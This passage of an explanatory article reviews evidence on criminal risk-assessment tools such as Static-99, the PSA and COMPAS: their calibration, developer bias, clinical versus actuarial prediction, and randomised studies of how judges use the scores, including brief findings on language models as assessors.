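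Only two of the 36 studies in a 2022 review reported calibration, and both concerned Static-99. Both studies measured it by the ratio of expected to observed reoffenders, which is 1 when the two numbers match. In a statewide American sample of 17,455 men the ratio was 1.90, so the tool predicted 190 reoffenders for every 100 recorded. If the error was the same at every score, a man at the bottom of the Static-99R high band, where the nominal risk is 19.6%, had a risk of only about 10% in that state. The other study followed 475 men in California and found a ratio of 1.30, but its margin of error ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the tool could have been well calibrated there or as far off as in the larger sample.

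Ogonah and colleagues found that only one of the 50 studies of psychiatric patients reported calibration. In *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, Singh, Fazel and colleagues (2014) also found that validation studies often did not report how many people in the high-risk group were actually violent. The Ministry of Justice is unusual in checking the calibration of its own predictors.

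How much poor calibration matters depends on the decision. If a prison has 100 programme places for the people at highest risk, it needs only a good ranking. If a judge reads that a man has a 30% chance of reoffending, or a law makes people above a certain percentage eligible for longer detention, the percentage itself has to be accurate. Poor calibration is often fairly easy to repair. An agency with local records can adjust the formula's starting constant until the predicted number of reoffenders matches the observed number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors that differ between groups are harder to fix. Fazel and colleagues cite research showing that the PCRA was poorly calibrated for younger and older people, so a single correction for everyone would not have been enough.

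### Results from designers and from independent researchers

In the 2022 review, studies typically reported higher AUCs when a developer of the tool was among the authors or when the sample was small. The highest AUC for Static-99 came from a study that had fewer than 500 participants and involved the tool's developers.

For the nine tools covered by the 2012 review, studies by a tool's designers have a pooled diagnostic odds ratio of 6.2, twice the 3.1 for independent studies. This ratio is the odds that a reoffender is flagged divided by the odds that a non-reoffender is flagged. For a tool that classifies both groups equally well, a ratio of 6.2 means classifying about 71% of each group correctly, and 3.1 means about 64%. The invented tool above, at 65%, is therefore close to the independent results. None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed the connection in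 a conflict-of-interest statement.

Designers can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, and they have reputations to protect, but the gap between their accuracy figures and independent ones does not prove that they distorted their results. They may train their assessors better, in which case the higher figure shows how accurate the tool can be under good conditions. An agency that buys the tool will use it under ordinary conditions, so the independent figure is a better guide to the accuracy it can expect.

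Some tools have no independent estimate of how well they predict reoffending. Fazel and colleagues found that only the developers had validated OASys and the Ohio Risk Assessment System, and they found no eligible study for two other American tools. They explain that government agencies fund most of this research and often commission the developers to do it. The Ministry of Justice's own researchers calculated the AUC of 0.770 for OGRS4/G, so readers should treat it with the same care, although the sample was very large. The sample also ranged from people with a single police caution to prolific offenders, and such a mixed group is probably easier to rank by risk than a group of prisoners alone.

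The same caution applies to the reviewers' own work. Fazel and colleagues mention OxRec as an example of a better tool, with an AUC of 0.76. That figure comes from a 2016 study, with Fazel as lead author, that both introduced and tested the tool.

### Applying a group rate to one person

Some psychologists deny that a group's reoffending rate can help a court sentence an individual. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) object that actuarial tools are built from group data but used to make "life-and-death decisions about individuals". According to Mossman's (2015) summary in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, they argue that the margin of error for an individual is so wide that the risk estimate is virtually meaningless.

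The argument begins with an ordinary statistical calculation. On the VRAG, 111 people in the original research fell into the fourth of nine risk categories, and about 17% of them were violent after release. Because 111 is a small sample, the true rate for people in this category could be somewhat higher or lower. Wilson's formula, a standard method from 1927, gives a 95% confidence interval for it:

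$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed proportion (0.17), $n$ is the number of people and $z$ is 1.96. With $n = 111$, the interval runs from 11% to 25%. Hart and colleagues then set $n$ to 1, reasoning that the court is dealing with one person, which widens the interval to between 1% and 86%. With $n = 1$, the intervals for people in quite different categories overlap almost completely, so Hart and colleagues concluded that the tool could not meaningfully distinguish between individuals.

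Hart and Cooke later used a different method, fitting a regression to four ratings for 90 sex offenders and calculating an interval for each man's risk. The intervals again overlapped almost entirely. They suggested that courts might have to exclude such tools from evidence. Two other psychologists, DeClue and Zavodny, cited their work when advising colleagues not to report estimates of individual risk.

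The first calculation sets $n$ to 1, which ignores 110 of the 111 past cases behind the estimate. $n$ is the number of those cases, and it does not change with the number of people being assessed. A sample of one also could not produce a rate of 17%, since one person is either violent or not.

Hart and colleagues' card-game example shows the same confusion. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. They say he can expect to win between 74% and 76% of 10,000 deals, but that the interval for a single deal is 12% to 99%. Three-quarters of the cards in the deck are not diamonds, so his chance of winning a single deal is exactly 75%. He can't be confident of winning because a 75% chance often fails, but his uncertainty about the result doesn't make the 75% less precise.

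Mossman argues that the purpose of a risk estimate is to help someone decide what to do when the outcome is uncertain, and that the group rate is useful for this. In his example, two sisters inherit nine jars of pennies, with numbers matching the nine VRAG categories. They bet on whether the next penny from a jar will come from the Denver mint, using a ticket that pays one dollar if it does. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, about 17% of the pennies have come from Denver, so one sister, Mary, values the ticket at 17 cents. If the individual interval of 1% to 86% were the right guide, she would have no reason to refuse the ticket at 60 cents, but anyone who kept buying at that price would soon lose a lot of money.

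His reply is convincing on the mathematics. The regression on 90 men doesn't support the argument either, because much of the width of those intervals probably reflects the small sample. Intervals of this kind would be very narrow if they were calculated from the 1.2 million cases behind OGRS4/G. The 44% calculated earlier for the man convicted of theft would then be a precise estimate of how often men with his age and record reoffend, but nobody would be much closer to knowing whether he will. If group data really were uninformative about individuals, the objection would also apply to an experienced probation officer, whose opinion of a new case depends on what happened in earlier ones.

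The story of the pennies also shows why a percentage risk is not a fixed property of a person, as height is. The other sister, Kathy, has heard that Denver pennies became steadily rarer over the years in which their aunt filled the jars. She therefore calculates a higher figure than Mary for the fourth jar and would gladly buy the ticket at 17 cents. Both estimates are reasonable given what each sister knows. In the same way, two sound tools that use different facts can give the same man different risks. "About 17 in 100 people with this score were violent" is therefore a more accurate statement in a report than "this man has a 17% risk".

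Mossman accepts that actuarial tools have many other problems. They depend on relationships found in particular populations at particular times, and clinicians are tempted to use them on groups for which researchers have not tested them. The designers of some tools also tell assessors to accept the score and ignore anything else they know. A man who has had a disabling stroke since his last offence may be much less dangerous than others with the same score. A court has to decide whether he is similar enough to the people in the original research for their reoffending rate to apply to him, and it cannot determine that from a confidence interval.

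## Professional judgement compared with formulas

It takes judgement to recognise that a stroke has changed a man's risk, and many professionals estimate risk without any formula. A tool with an AUC of 0.65 is still useful if their estimates are less accurate. The best evidence suggests that they are, although much of the older research supporting this view was poor and probably exaggerated the difference.

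### How professionals reach an estimate

A few factors usually account for judges' decisions, although judges say they weigh many facts about a defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 bail study by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges claimed to consider pending charges, criminal history, employment and local ties but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. In 2003, Dhami found the same pattern in data from two British courts.

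Which facts a professional picks, and whether they use them the same way each time, matter more than how many they use. The PSA uses nine, and rules of thumb can be surprisingly accurate.

Judges deciding bail often give too much weight to the current charge. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared bail decisions in New York City with a machine-learning model's predictions. Judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as risky when the charge was serious. But a man accused of shoplifting who has missed ten court dates is probably more likely to miss his next one than a man facing his first charge, even a serious one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that judges overrate the charge because it comes to mind easily.

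Moral disapproval can distort an estimate in a similar way. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* describes a 2018 study of 151 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in the Netherlands. When judging sexual offenders, they gave more weight to a lack of empathy for the victim than to some better predictors of reoffending, such as never having had an intimate relationship. A court may reasonably blame an offender more for lacking empathy, but research has not shown that this lack is linked to sexual reoffending.

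Two professionals may also disagree about the same case. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases from Harris County and found that the same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The 55% is probably lower than the court's usual rate of agreement. Magistrates refused a personal bond (release without a cash payment) in 82.5% of the cases in the dataset, and two magistrates refusing at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time. Even so, the gap between 76% and 55% suggests that the decision depends a good deal on who hears the case.

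Manchanda and colleagues also argue that the magistrates behave much like algorithms. For 17 of the 21, a small decision tree using facts such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations reproduced at least 85% of decisions, after the researchers excluded the cases that no simple model could explain. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting a refusal would be right 82.5% of the time across the whole dataset.

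Some disagreement between judges is about values. A strict judge and a lenient one may both think a man has a 30% chance of offending and still disagree about whether to release him, because they differ on which kind of mistake is worse. Other disagreement has nothing to do with the defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which a run of decisions in one direction made the opposite decision more likely in the next case, as if the judge expected the results to even out.

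In-Mind reports that experts who testify in court tend to reach conclusions that suit the side that hired them, a bias known as adversarial allegiance. The effect is larger for items that need judgement, such as attitudes, but researchers have also measured it on tools that contain only static factors, such as the number of previous offences, which two evaluators should count identically. Some of the difference in real cases could arise because lawyers choose experts whose scores usually help them, but In-Mind attributes it to loyalty or subtle pressure that the experts may not notice. It suggests not telling evaluators who requested the assessment. A court that receives a score from one side's expert should have someone else check the items, even if the tool is actuarial.

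### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the modern debate, also gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula. An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still trust that estimate. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but in this case the injury matters more than all the factors it includes.

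The example justifies only a narrow kind of exception. A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is large and obvious. A disabling stroke in a man with a long record of violence is a fair equivalent. An officer's feeling that a prisoner was sincere in his interview is not, because nobody can verify it and its effect on reoffending is unknown. The makeshift weapon in the HMPPS example falls in between. It can be verified and the score leaves it out, but weapons in cells are probably common enough for researchers to measure how much they add to the risk.

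A professional who overrides a tool also has to be right more often than wrong to improve its results. Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no prediction and is right about 70 people in every 100. An officer who reverses 20 of its predictions improves the results only if more than ten of the reversals are correct. If he picked the 20 at random, about six would be correct and 14 would replace a right answer with a wrong one. He therefore has to pick out cases in which the tool is wrong more than half the time, compared with 30% overall. He can easily identify such a case from a doctor's report of a broken leg, but most of what an officer learns in an interview is far less decisive.

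### Seventy years of comparisons

Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians with a mechanical rule for combining the same kind of information. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available on violence and estimated that at most one in three clinical predictions of violence was correct.

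The early findings did not persuade American courts to exclude psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the American Psychiatric Association presented those findings to the US Supreme Court in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) and argued that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness at all. The Court replied that this was like asking it to "disinvent the wheel". Almost thirty years later, in *Coble v. Texas*, a psychiatrist relied on his own unstructured judgement to call a defendant high risk, although he had not met the man for 18 years. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2011, and the death sentence stood.

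The figure of one in three is weaker evidence against clinicians than it appears. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (2023) argues that it is an oversimplification to call modern tools better than clinicians. In the 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues, a median of 41% of the people flagged by structured tools went on to be violent, which is not much higher than a third. Neither figure is a fair measure of skill, because the share of correct flags depends heavily on the base rate of violence. Mossman reanalysed the older research in 1994 using AUCs, which avoid this problem, and concluded that clinicians predicted violence modestly better than chance.

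A 2021 umbrella review by Viljoen and colleagues covered nine earlier reviews, including six meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Five of the six found that structured methods predicted at least one type of offending significantly better than unstructured judgement, and the sixth found a difference in the same direction. The pooled AUCs for unstructured judgement were mostly between 0.56 and just under 0.64, a range Viljoen and colleagues call small. Most AUCs for tools are higher.

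They then examined the 46 original studies of unstructured judgement behind these reviews, with 11,174 participants, and rated 89% of them as having a high risk of bias. Nearly two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and six followed people for a week or less. The more serious problems concerned what the researchers had compared:

- Only about a third of the studies recorded anyone's explicit judgement of risk. In 41%, the researchers inferred it from a legal decision, so that a recommendation for release counted as a prediction of no offending. Another 26% used other substitutes, such as a patient's general prognosis.
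- Only 12 of the 46 tested a risk tool on the same people.
- Of the ten studies that compared unstructured judgement with a statistical model, nine used a model that nobody had tested on a fresh sample. Mossman's 1994 figures show how much this matters. Models had an average AUC of 0.89 on the people used to build them and 0.71 on new people.
- In 84% of the studies, the unstructured judgements came from professionals at work, while researchers produced all the structured ratings purely for study.

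A psychiatrist who thinks a patient is dangerous will probably watch him more closely or change his treatment. If this prevents an assault, the psychiatrist's prediction counts as wrong. A formula's score that only researchers see doesn't affect the patient's care, so its measured accuracy isn't reduced in this way. This bias and the untested models both favour the formulas, so the older studies probably overstate their advantage.

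Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* summarises two older meta-analyses of statistical and clinical prediction. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 studies and found statistical predictions about 10% more accurate. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 67 and found them 13% more accurate overall and 17% more accurate for violence and crime. Both meta-analyses included many other subjects, such as vocational assessments, and neither had more than ten studies on offending. They also tested models made for research instead of tools that agencies use, so the 17% is a weak guide to how much accuracy a probation service would gain.

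The same team later carried out the review it had called for. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) registered their methods in advance and included only studies that compared a tool directly with unstructured judgement. They found 31 such studies, with 169 effect sizes and 45,673 risk judgements. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did. The result held after they accounted for risk of bias, and it did not depend on the population, the setting or how researchers measured reoffending.

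This is the best evidence that tools predict better than unaided professionals. The difference may still be small, because with so many judgements even a small difference could be statistically significant. An agency that relies on unstructured opinion should expect a suitable tool to improve accuracy, though probably only modestly.

Nobody has properly tested why the tools do better. The 2021 review suggests that they may direct attention to the right facts, weight those facts better or reduce the influence of first impressions. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a smaller gap between clinicians and tools when the clinicians knew the base rate, and clinicians tend to predict too much violence when they rely on their own judgement. Telling an officer how often similar people reoffend may therefore provide part of the benefit of a tool at almost no cost.

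### Structured professional judgement

Structured professional judgement seems to predict about as well as an actuarial tool, even though the assessor decides the final rating. According to Palo Alto University, Laura Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies found the two approaches comparable, especially when researchers used the assessor's final rating instead of adding up the items. Singh, Grann and Fazel reached a similar conclusion in 2011 from 68 studies with 25,980 participants. The 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues also found that the type of tool made no significant difference.

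The reviews do not all agree. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) studied sexual offending and found that actuarial tools outperformed unstructured judgement by a wider margin than structured professional judgement did, though few studies had compared actuarial tools directly with structured professional judgement. Singh and Fazel (2010), in *Forensic Risk Assessment*, counted 40 reviews and meta-analyses on risk assessment published between 1995 and 2009 and noted that their conclusions sometimes conflicted.

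Researchers often add up the item ratings on a tool such as the HCR-20 and use the total as a score, which turns it into an actuarial tool and leaves the professional's judgement untested. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended* (2012) says that structured judgement tools used this way predict about as well as actuarial ones. It adds that some studies found the assessor's own rating more accurate, but there were too few to be confident. The 2025 meta-analysis also compared total scores with unstructured judgement. There is therefore good evidence that a prescribed list of factors helps, but much less that the assessor's final decision improves on it. The main evidence that the decision at least does not reduce accuracy is Guy's survey, an unpublished doctoral dissertation.

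Professional judgement and formulas differ so little in accuracy that the choice between them should depend on what the assessment is for. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* (2022), structured clinical tools produce categories that nobody should read as probabilities. Researchers therefore can't check their calibration, and they can't be used to apply a law that ties detention to a certain percentage risk. But a hospital planning a patient's discharge also needs to know what might lead him to violence and how staff could prevent it. Unlike a total score, a written account of his risk helps with that.

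### Laboratory studies and the effect of feedback

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid recruited laypeople through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them descriptions of real defendants. The participants had no training, but they predicted reoffending about as accurately as the COMPAS formula.

The participants also learned after each of their 50 predictions whether it had been right, feedback that professionals almost never get. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues tested how much this feedback mattered. Viljoen and colleagues report that the tools did significantly better than participants who received no feedback. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a third study, by Biswas and colleagues in 2020, also gave no feedback and found considerably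 lower human accuracy than Dressel and Farid had.

Feedback probably worked by teaching participants how common reoffending was and which facts tended to go with it. A regression estimates the same things from its data. Probation officers and judges learn much less from experience, because they may wait years to find out whether a prediction was right and never hear about most of the people who don't reoffend. Lin and colleagues' version is therefore closer to real practice, and the 2018 result doesn't show that an unaided judge can match COMPAS.

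Neither experiment closely resembles a courtroom, though. Participants saw short lists of relevant facts, while a judge also gets police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an argument by Goel and colleagues that such lists improve human predictions by removing distractions. The lists also leave out anything that a good professional might notice and a formula would miss. A fair test of professionals needs real cases, but these bring two other problems.

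### Why real decisions are hard to score

In-Mind describes Thomas, who was sentenced in the Netherlands in 1993 to four years in prison and compulsory psychiatric treatment for an arson that injured nobody. Professionals thought him too dangerous to release, and he remained in confinement until 2008. In-Mind treats their assessment as inaccurate because a tool would probably have rated him as low risk. The assessment may have been inaccurate, but his time in confinement is not evidence of that, because he had little opportunity to set another fire.

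Researchers who compare judges with formulas face the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome, such as whether someone reoffended, and researchers see it only for people whom a judge chose to release. If a formula would have released someone whom the judge jailed, they have to guess what that person would have done.

Researchers can estimate how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released by looking at released people with the same recorded facts, but those people may have posed less risk. Suppose two men have the same age, charge and record, and the judge jails only one of them because he threatened a witness during the hearing, which the data don't record. If researchers assume that he would have behaved like the other man, they will probably underestimate his risk, and a formula that would have released him will look better than it should.

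The other problem, omitted payoffs, arises when researchers consider only reoffending and ignore the other things a decision-maker is trying to achieve. A judge may imprison a man for a grave crime even though he is very unlikely to reoffend. If researchers treat the sentence as a prediction of reoffending, they will count it as a false positive, although the judge made no such prediction. Sentencing decisions are therefore especially poor evidence of how well judges predict.

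### Replacing judges in simulations

Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the omitted-payoff problem by studying bail, where the law allowed the judges in their sample to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. They dealt with selective labels by using the court's random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency.

As an invented example, suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants, so the two groups should be much alike. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 miss court. The researchers use the formula to pick out the 100 people with the highest scores among the lenient judge's 900. They don't have to guess what those 100 would have done, because the lenient judge released them all. If 55 of them missed court, jailing those 100 would have left 800 people free and 125 missed appearances, compared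 with 150 for the strict judge. The formula would therefore have done better than the strict judge with the same number in jail.

This method can't show how the people jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations for this group under several assumptions about how much the judges knew that wasn't in the data.

In simulation, the formula reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. Both figures assume that courts would always follow the formula.

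Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges jailed extra defendants from every level of predicted risk, instead of just adding the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. They also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, without using data on who later missed court, and even this model did better than the judges. It presumably captured how they usually decided and left out some of their inconsistency. Some of the judges' departures from their usual rules in individual cases therefore seem to make their decisions worse.

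Rambachan (2024) used the same New York data but assumed less about what judges wanted. A judge who jails many low-risk people may care more about preventing misconduct than about keeping people out of jail. Rambachan therefore looked for errors that differences in preference could not explain, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with a formula only where they made such mistakes improved the results, but replacing them in every decision had ambiguous effects that depended on the weight given to each kind of error. This supports a more limited use of formulas than one might conclude from the headline figures from 2018.

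There is much less evidence on sentencing. In 2003 Virginia introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders for diversion from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that if judges had always followed it, there would have been shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. As the example of the threatened witness shows, this assumption may be wrong, so the true increase in reoffending could be larger.

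### A formula that did worse than judges

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reached the opposite conclusion about the PSA. Using data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, they found that always following the tool's recommendations would have produced more errors than letting the judges decide alone.

Judges in their study chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases someone without a deposit. The researchers counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person then missed court or was charged with a new offence. In 284 of the 943 cases that judges decided without seeing the PSA, its recommendation differed from the judge's decision. In 195 of these, the judge chose a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, so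 the researchers could generally see which had been right. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail, so they could not observe what would have happened on a signature bond. They therefore calculated the best and worst results for the PSA that were consistent with the data. The tool still made significantly more errors than the judges on missed court dates and on new violent crime, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it.

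This contradicts the New York results less directly than it seems to. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a complex model on local data and compared it with judges who jailed the same number of people. The PSA is far simpler, and in Dane County it recommended cash bail much more often than the judges imposed it (36% of the 943 cases, compared with 25%). A separate local formula turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation, so the scores could rank people reasonably well and still lead to bad advice if the formula's threshold is too low.

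The result also depends on how errors are counted. If both kinds of mistake count equally, cash bail reduces expected errors only when the person is more likely than not to misbehave. Very few defendants are that likely to commit a violent crime before trial, so on that outcome a judge who never set cash bail would probably score well. A county that considers a violent crime much worse than an unnecessary demand for bail would weigh the errors differently, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' method allows for that. Still, the result is a good reason not to follow the Dane County recommendations automatically, and to raise the threshold for recommending cash bail before abandoning the scores.

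### Language models as assessors

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, as a replacement for the judge. It classified people less accurately than the judges did. Few other studies have checked a language model's classifications against what defendants went on to do. The paper dates from October 2024, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable models available two years later.

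*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), a pilot study, compared how human experts and several language models assessed invented forensic cases using the latest version of the HCR-20. The models gave higher overall risk scores and agreed with one another more than the humans did. Their assessments focused on historical and static factors and often recommended more intensive management, while the experts paid more attention to recent improvement and the potential for rehabilitation.

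The study cannot show which ratings were more accurate, because the cases are fictional and there are no reoffending outcomes to compare them with. The models' agreement isn't evidence of accuracy either, because assessors who rated everybody as high risk would agree perfectly. The paper suggests that combining AI analysis with professional expertise could make assessments more consistent. This is plausible, but the assessments could also become consistently too harsh. Researchers could test accuracy by giving the models old case files, with any mention of later events removed, and comparing the ratings with the people's subsequent criminal records.

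## What judges and officers do when given a score

A tool that predicts better than a judge can still fail to improve the judge's decisions. The tool's AUC is the same however the judge uses it, but the accuracy of her decisions depends on when she follows it. Suppose that a judge and a tool each predict whether 100 defendants will reoffend, and that the judge is right about 65 of them and the tool about 70. They disagree on 25 defendants, and the tool is right about 15 of these and the judge about ten. If the judge sees the tool's predictions but ignores them, she is still right about 65 defendants. If she always follows them, she is right about 70. If she follows the tool only in the ten disagreements where she had been right, she falls to 55, which is worse than either alone. If she could tell who was right each time, she would reach 80.

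A judge may also have good reasons to depart from an accurate score. She may accept that a man is likely to reoffend and still release him because his offence was minor. Or she may learn little new from the score, since it often comes from a criminal record that the prosecutor will mention anyway. Finding out how a score affects decisions requires studying decisions made with and without it.

### The Dane County trial

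The best study of this kind is the randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. The trial concerns bail, so it doesn't provide direct evidence about sentencing or parole.

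A clerk gave each new case the next number in sequence, and staff calculated the PSA for every case. The judge received a printout only if the number ended in an even digit. It showed the scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into one group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, court commissioners make these decisions and are free to disregard the PSA.

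The county assigned cases in this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, counting only the first case for anyone arrested more than once. The judge chose between a signature bond and cash bail. Staff calculated the PSA even when the judge didn't see it, so the counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues show how often judges' decisions would have matched it anyway.

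| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between about two and ten points. It moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it. These shifts almost cancelled out, so the number of people given cash bail hardly changed, although who got it did. Judges who saw a recommendation for cash bail still rejected it nearly half the time.

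The next question is whether the judges changed their decisions in the right cases. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can count the unnecessary cash bails in either group. But researchers can estimate the *difference* between the groups, because random assignment should give each group about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If judges who see the PSA correctly give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be imposing unnecessary cash bail on fewer of them.

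The preliminary counts in Imai and colleagues' paper allow a simple version of this calculation. Without the PSA, 52.4% of all cases ended in a signature bond with no new offence, and 22.4% in a signature bond followed by a new offence. With the PSA, the figures were 53.1% and 21.3%. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points and mistaken signature bonds by about 1.1, for a total of roughly 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about nine fewer errors per 100 cases to between five and six more.

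In their final version, published in September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more sophisticated estimate, and also found no significant change in the judges' errors. They describe their estimates as "relatively precise", but if their intervals are similar to the one above, they could easily have missed a benefit of three or four fewer errors per 100 cases. The trial is good evidence that the PSA did not transform bail decisions in Dane County, but the PSA may still have had a smaller effect.

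Judges might also have learned how the PSA works from the cases in which they saw it, and applied the same reasoning to the others. That would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that a judge's treatment of one case affected the next and found none, but this check may miss a slow change in a judge's habits over a year.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then searched for a rule about when to show judges the PSA. The best rule they found would show the PSA only for people who had fairly high scores for missed court dates and new offences and were also flagged for violence. This rule would have prevented only about one error in every 100 cases. They also found no sign that judges who saw the PSA were better at choosing when to depart from it.

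Imai and colleagues noticed that the PSA may have affected decisions about women and men differently. With the PSA, the share of women given a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Changes of this size could easily be due to chance, and the PSA does not use gender. They found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judges' decisions.

All these figures come from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report sent to the county in January 2024. A county deciding whether to keep the PSA should give that report more weight than the interim figures. A sample two and a half times as large would narrow the interval above by more than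 a third, though it would still be too wide to detect a very small benefit.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges have more reasons to depart from a prediction at sentencing, because they also have to consider what the offender deserves. Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders was meant to free prison space by diverting the lowest-risk quarter of drug and property offenders who would otherwise have gone to prison or jail. For people who scored below a threshold, the sentencing guidelines also recommended an alternative such as probation. A separate tool for sexual offences raised the top of the recommended range for people with high scores. Judges could disregard the recommendations based on either tool.

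*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges did change their sentencing in response to the scores. The 2019 version reports longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. These changes roughly cancelled out, much as they did in Dane County. The state had told judges that the tool was meant to reduce the prison population, but incarceration did not fall overall, and the study detected no fall in reoffending.

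Part of the explanation is that judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raised their scores, and a judge who followed the tool would have sent more young people to prison than one who ignored their age. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. By doing the same, Virginia's judges lost much of the benefit the tool could have provided.

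Judges' leniency towards young defendants is another example of the omitted-payoffs problem. It should not be counted as bad prediction, because judges are weighing more than risk. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that some earlier studies overestimated judges' prediction errors by overlooking this. If a legislature wants judges to treat youth as mitigating, they will always find it hard to use a score that treats it as aggravating. The state should settle that conflict before it introduces the tool, instead of leaving it to each judge.

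*HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), a Harvard Data Science Initiative notice for a talk by Stevenson, mentions racial disparities both in the Virginia scores and in the way judges applied them. Even if an agency changed the formula so that Black and white defendants got the same scores on average, judges could still treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently. Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky found that when a tool rated defendants as moderate risk, judges were more likely to override the recommendation against money bail if the defendant was Black.

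An experiment with invented cases suggests that an offender's wealth can change how judges respond to a risk assessment. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a description of a convicted drug offender, varying whether he was relatively poor or affluent and whether the file included a risk assessment. Including the assessment lowered the share of judges who would imprison the affluent man from about 60% to 44%, but raised the share who would imprison the poor man from about 46% to 61%. The judges were not passing real sentences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to court. The experiment does show that scores do not always make judges' decisions more uniform, although that is one of the main reasons for introducing them.

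Judges in Virginia also appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson found something similar in Kentucky, the second case study in a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). A law that took effect there in 2011 required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Bail practice changed noticeably at first, though releases rose only a little, and judges then gradually returned to their old habits. Nobody has established why this happens. Judges may stop paying attention to a form once it is no longer new, and they rarely hear how their cases turn out, so they get no reminder that the scores are useful. An evaluation that stops after the first year may therefore overstate a tool's lasting influence.

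### Parole in Pennsylvania

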